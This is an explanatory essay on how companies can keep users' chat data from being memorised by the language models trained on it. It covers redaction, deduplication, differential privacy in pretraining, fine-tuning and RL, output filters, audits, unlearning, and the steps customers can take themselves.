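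Researchers often test redaction tools by planting made-up details in text, which makes the tools look better than they are. The redaction software in *CyberCane* (2026), a system for detecting phishing emails, caught every planted date in three common formats but missed 8 of 25 naturally occurring personal details in a sample of 28 emails. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could be from about 13% to 56%.

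A stricter filter also removes more harmless text. In *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for assistants that can see a user's screen kept only about 76% of the harmless content on types of screen that were new to it. For example, it removed the server address that a support engineer would have been asking about. The screens were artificial, but the same problem would arise in training, since a model can't learn to fix a configuration file from an example with the relevant line missing. The model could learn more if the filter replaced real details with realistic fake ones instead of removing them.

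### What remains after the names are gone

Redaction tools look for details that identify people or unlock accounts, and a trade secret may contain neither. Mireshghallah and colleagues quote a *WildChat* message saying that a business contact had agreed to a price of 1.75 instead of 2.00. The detector flagged only the first names. No list of forbidden details would include the firm's discovery that pausing the cooling prevents cracks, because it looks like ordinary technical advice.

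Personal stories have the same weakness. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that wasn't an identifying detail. A chat about a divorce, a rare illness and a job at the only school in a small town can identify someone without naming anybody. Several chats by the same person reveal more when combined. *WildChat* scrambles users' IP addresses, but *WildFeedback* notes that researchers could still use the scrambled versions to connect conversations from the same user.

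### Removing text that a model is likely to memorise

Deduplication removes the repeated text that a model is most likely to memorise. For chats, the company has to compare passages instead of whole conversations, or it will miss a memo that someone pasted into several chats.

Removing duplicates takes a modest amount of computing power, but developers sometimes want repetition. Google sampled some documents up to seven times when it trained VaultGemma, a model designed for privacy, because it weighted some sources more heavily than others. Deduplication also isn't enough on its own, since the models that Borkar and colleagues trained on deduplicated web text still memorised some of it.

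The same researchers tried to predict which passages a student model would memorise before training it. Their classifier used only two measurements: how well the teacher predicted the passage and how much a standard program could compress it. It identified every memorised passage in the test set, with very few false alarms. The test set had three ordinary passages for each memorised one, whereas the full data had over a thousand. At the same error rate, the classifier would correctly flag the 706 memorised passages in the full data and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Removing them all would still discard only a small share of the million passages.

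However, this method mainly finds repetitive, formulaic text, so it would probably miss a random access key. The results also don't carry over between kinds of model, because Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models trained on the same passages each memorised an entirely different subset of them.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record says. Suppose a company could train a model twice, once with the engineer's memo and once without. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The guarantee is that for any set S of possible models,

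P(model in S, with the memo) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the memo) + δ

and the same holds with the two runs swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means the memo makes little difference. The term δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions, and developers set it very low.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, explain how differential privacy limits membership inference. The share of training records that an attack correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of other records it wrongly flags, plus δ. If an attack wrongly flags 0.1% of other records, it can identify at most about 0.3% of the training records at ε = 1 and 0.7% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Real attacks may still identify far fewer records than the formula allows.

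The usual method adds clipping and random noise to ordinary training. At each step, the program calculates every record's gradient separately and clips it, shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. If C is 1 and the memo's gradient has length 5, the program divides that gradient by 5. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights. Clipping should matter most for text like the access key, which tends to produce a large gradient because the model predicts it badly.

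Differential privacy limits the memo's whole influence on the weights, so it protects the price and the cooling method as well as the name and the key. A redaction tool can't do this because it only removes particular words. But differential privacy doesn't hide something the model can learn from many other records.

### One prompt, one person or one firm?

A differential privacy guarantee applies to a unit that the developer chooses, such as a passage, a prompt or a user. If someone contributes k units, the guarantee for all of them together, called group privacy, is weaker because ε grows to kε and δ grows to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ.

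With a guarantee of ε = 1 per prompt, e^ε is about 2.7 for a single prompt. For a user with five prompts, ε is 5 and e^ε is about 148, so an attack with a 0.1% false-alarm rate could find up to 15% of such users. For a user with 50 prompts, ε is 50 and e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of about 10²³, so the formula no longer guarantees any privacy.

That is the worst case, in which all 50 prompts push the model in the same direction. Fifty unrelated questions would usually reveal much less about any one secret, but 50 chats about the same client might come closer to the worst case.

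A developer could give each prompt a guarantee of ε = 0.02, but that would need far more noise. A better solution is to combine all of a user's prompts into one gradient and clip the result once, although the model then learns less from its heaviest users. This wouldn't fully protect the engineer's firm if 200 employees pasted the same contract template from separate accounts. The firm would need a guarantee that covered all its employees as one unit.

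### The cost in pretraining and fine-tuning

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion weights that Google trained on a collection of 13 trillion tokens. It was then the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 400-token memo would fit in one sequence, but if the engineer pasted it into ten chats, it could occupy ten sequences, for a combined ε of 20.

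Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples with 50-token prompts and detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B. It answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40%, and 52% of easy science questions, compared with 71%. Trivia probably suffered most because many facts appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from so few. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss from differential privacy, since Google used an older training recipe for VaultGemma than for Gemma 3. Google estimated that private models were about five years behind ordinary ones.

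Private training also takes more computing power. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's post announcing the model, explains that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches. The program adds the noise once per batch, so a larger batch spreads it over more records. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. A company with millions of users could fill such batches more easily than a firm fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

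There appears to be no larger successor yet. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) instead presents Google's tools for fine-tuning existing models privately. Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and the base model may already have memorised other people's data.

Noor and colleagues measured how much accuracy small models lose when fine-tuned with differential privacy. At ε = 8, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 90% to 77%. Its accuracy at identifying how two sentences relate, where guessing scores about 33%, fell from 80% to 48%. Tightening the guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each task, so most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all.

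### Private reinforcement learning

RL needs a different approach because the model generates new text from each prompt. Zhao and colleagues developed what they believe is the first differentially private method for RL with verifiable rewards. The unit of privacy is one prompt with its correct answer.

Scoring answers in groups makes this hard. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in these experiments, and the advantage of each depends on the scores of the other seven. Clipping each answer's gradient to C separately would let a single prompt change the total by up to 8C, and hiding that change would take eight times as much noise. The researchers instead combined the eight answers into one gradient and clipped it once, so the number of answers doesn't affect the privacy guarantee.

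This works only if the program compares scores within each prompt's own group. Some training software could also adjust scores across a whole batch. One customer's prompt would then change the gradients for other customers' prompts, which would break the guarantee.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5 1.5B at ε = 8, training only a small set of added weights. The table compares accuracy before and after RL:

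| Task | Before RL | Private RL | Ordinary RL | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.1% | 85% |
| School maths | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 90% |
| Common-sense questions | 66.8% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 45% |

The high percentages for maths partly reflect how little there was to gain. About half of the private model's improvement on competition maths came from putting answers in the required format. The percentages are also rough, because the ordinary maths runs used different settings and each was done only once. On common-sense questions, where RL had more room to improve the model, private training scored almost six points lower than ordinary training. The researchers think the noise caused this gap, since on the maths tasks it was eight to nine times as large as the biggest possible clipped signal.

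The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak, especially for someone with many prompts. But at the noise level for ε = 1, competition maths accuracy fell by only about 0.6 points. Private supervised fine-tuning with the same ε produced no measurable gain on either maths task, even with full worked solutions. RL may therefore be the better choice for a company with a fixed privacy budget, at least when a program can check the answers. Nobody has yet shown this on a large model or on chats.

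No program can check a summary of the engineer's memo in this way, so a company would use a reward model. It could train the reward model on customers' preferences with differential privacy, then use it to train the chatbot. Later training with the reward model can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. If the company also used the customers' prompts in RL, it would need to protect those separately.

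### Cheaper choices

Some changes to ordinary training have much smaller drawbacks. A company can use sensitive conversations only to train a reward model, which led to far less memorisation than fine-tuning when Pappu and colleagues tested it on code. However, the chatbot then never learns directly from a user's good correction. Masking users' turns during fine-tuning is already common and involves a similar trade-off, though the model still trains on anything the reply repeats from those turns.

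Another option with few drawbacks is to choose soft over hard distillation, so that the student inherits less of what only the teacher memorised. Soft distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company usually can't get from a competitor's chatbot. Neither method reduced quality in the Pythia experiments by Borkar and colleagues, where even the hard-distilled student beat an ordinarily fine-tuned model of the same size on two language tests.

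Making fewer passes over the data also reduces memorisation and saves computing time. But it can make the model worse, since reasoning models have improved with as many as 16 passes over a small set of examples. I would repeat only text that the company wrote or bought, and use each customer's conversation once.

General-purpose techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely seem to help less. Liu and colleagues found that they gave limited protection against membership inference after RL. Rewriting the model's answers before anyone saw them reduced what an auditor could detect from the text. That hides the evidence from someone who sees only the answers, but it doesn't change the weights.

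### Filters on the model's answers

An output filter compares each answer with protected text and blocks answers that contain long matches. It is quick to add and doesn't require retraining, but it misses paraphrases. Looser matching would catch more of them but also block more harmless answers, including ones that contain standard contract clauses. The company must also keep some form of the protected conversations to compare against, which is another sensitive dataset to protect.

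A filter can look for types of personal detail instead of particular texts, but it works less well when the formatting is unusual. In OpenAI's tests of its Privacy Filter, the tool found 63% of personal details with odd spacing and 67% of those with numbers written as words.

OpenAI lets users ask it to remove verifiable personal data from model outputs, according to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*. As described, this option applies only to outputs, so the data may remain in the model's weights.

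### Audits before release

A company can also test a model for memorised conversations before releasing it. This mainly takes computing time, but it also adds a delay that would be hard to fit into Cursor's release cycle.

An audit that finds no memorisation in random samples can still miss rare secrets. If none of a million random passages is memorised, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about three in a million. At that rate, a collection of 13 trillion tokens would contain about 38,000 memorised sequences of VaultGemma's length. Audits should therefore concentrate on the text that would do the most harm if leaked, such as keys, contact details and passages that recur across many chats.

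Planted canaries help to measure the overall risk, but they can't show that a particular customer's memo is safe.

### Does unlearning remove text or hide it?

The surest way to remove a memo from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with a short round of extra training, for example by lowering the probability the model gives to the memo's text.

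A model can stop producing a text and still store it, as Llama 3.1 405B did with books that it reproduced again after fine-tuning. A drop in copying therefore isn't evidence that the model no longer stores the text. This case doesn't prove that deliberate unlearning fails, because Meta wasn't trying to make the model forget those books.

A convincing test would fine-tune the model again after unlearning, sample many answers and compare them with answers from a model that never trained on the memo. Verifying unlearning is now its own research subject, and Google Research announced a framework for auditing it in June 2026.

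Removing some text can also lead a model to memorise other text. Borkar and colleagues found this with only four passages when they retrained their student model, but a company should still repeat its audit after each deletion.

### What customers can control

The engineer has the most control before pressing Enter. The memo's summary doesn't depend on the access key, so the engineer can delete it. The engineer can also replace the client's name with a placeholder and the price with a made-up one, then restore both in the finished summary. These edits don't work for the question about cracked parts, because the chatbot can't give useful advice without the details that make the method valuable. For that question, the firm could use a model on its own computers, which may be less capable, or a business account with strict terms.

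On a personal account, the engineer should turn training off in the settings and avoid the feedback buttons, which can override that choice. Google still keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*. The firm should keep keys out of any file a coding assistant can read.

If the engineer has already pasted the key, the firm should replace it on the server immediately. The old key is then useless, even if a model memorised it and every log survives. The firm can't replace a client's name this way, and changing the supplier's price means negotiating again.

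Only the provider can choose the training method, limit the number of passes over the data, remove repeated passages, add differential privacy or test the finished model. A large customer can ask for these measures in its contract, along with the results of extraction tests. An individual user can't negotiate such terms and has to rely on whatever the provider publishes.
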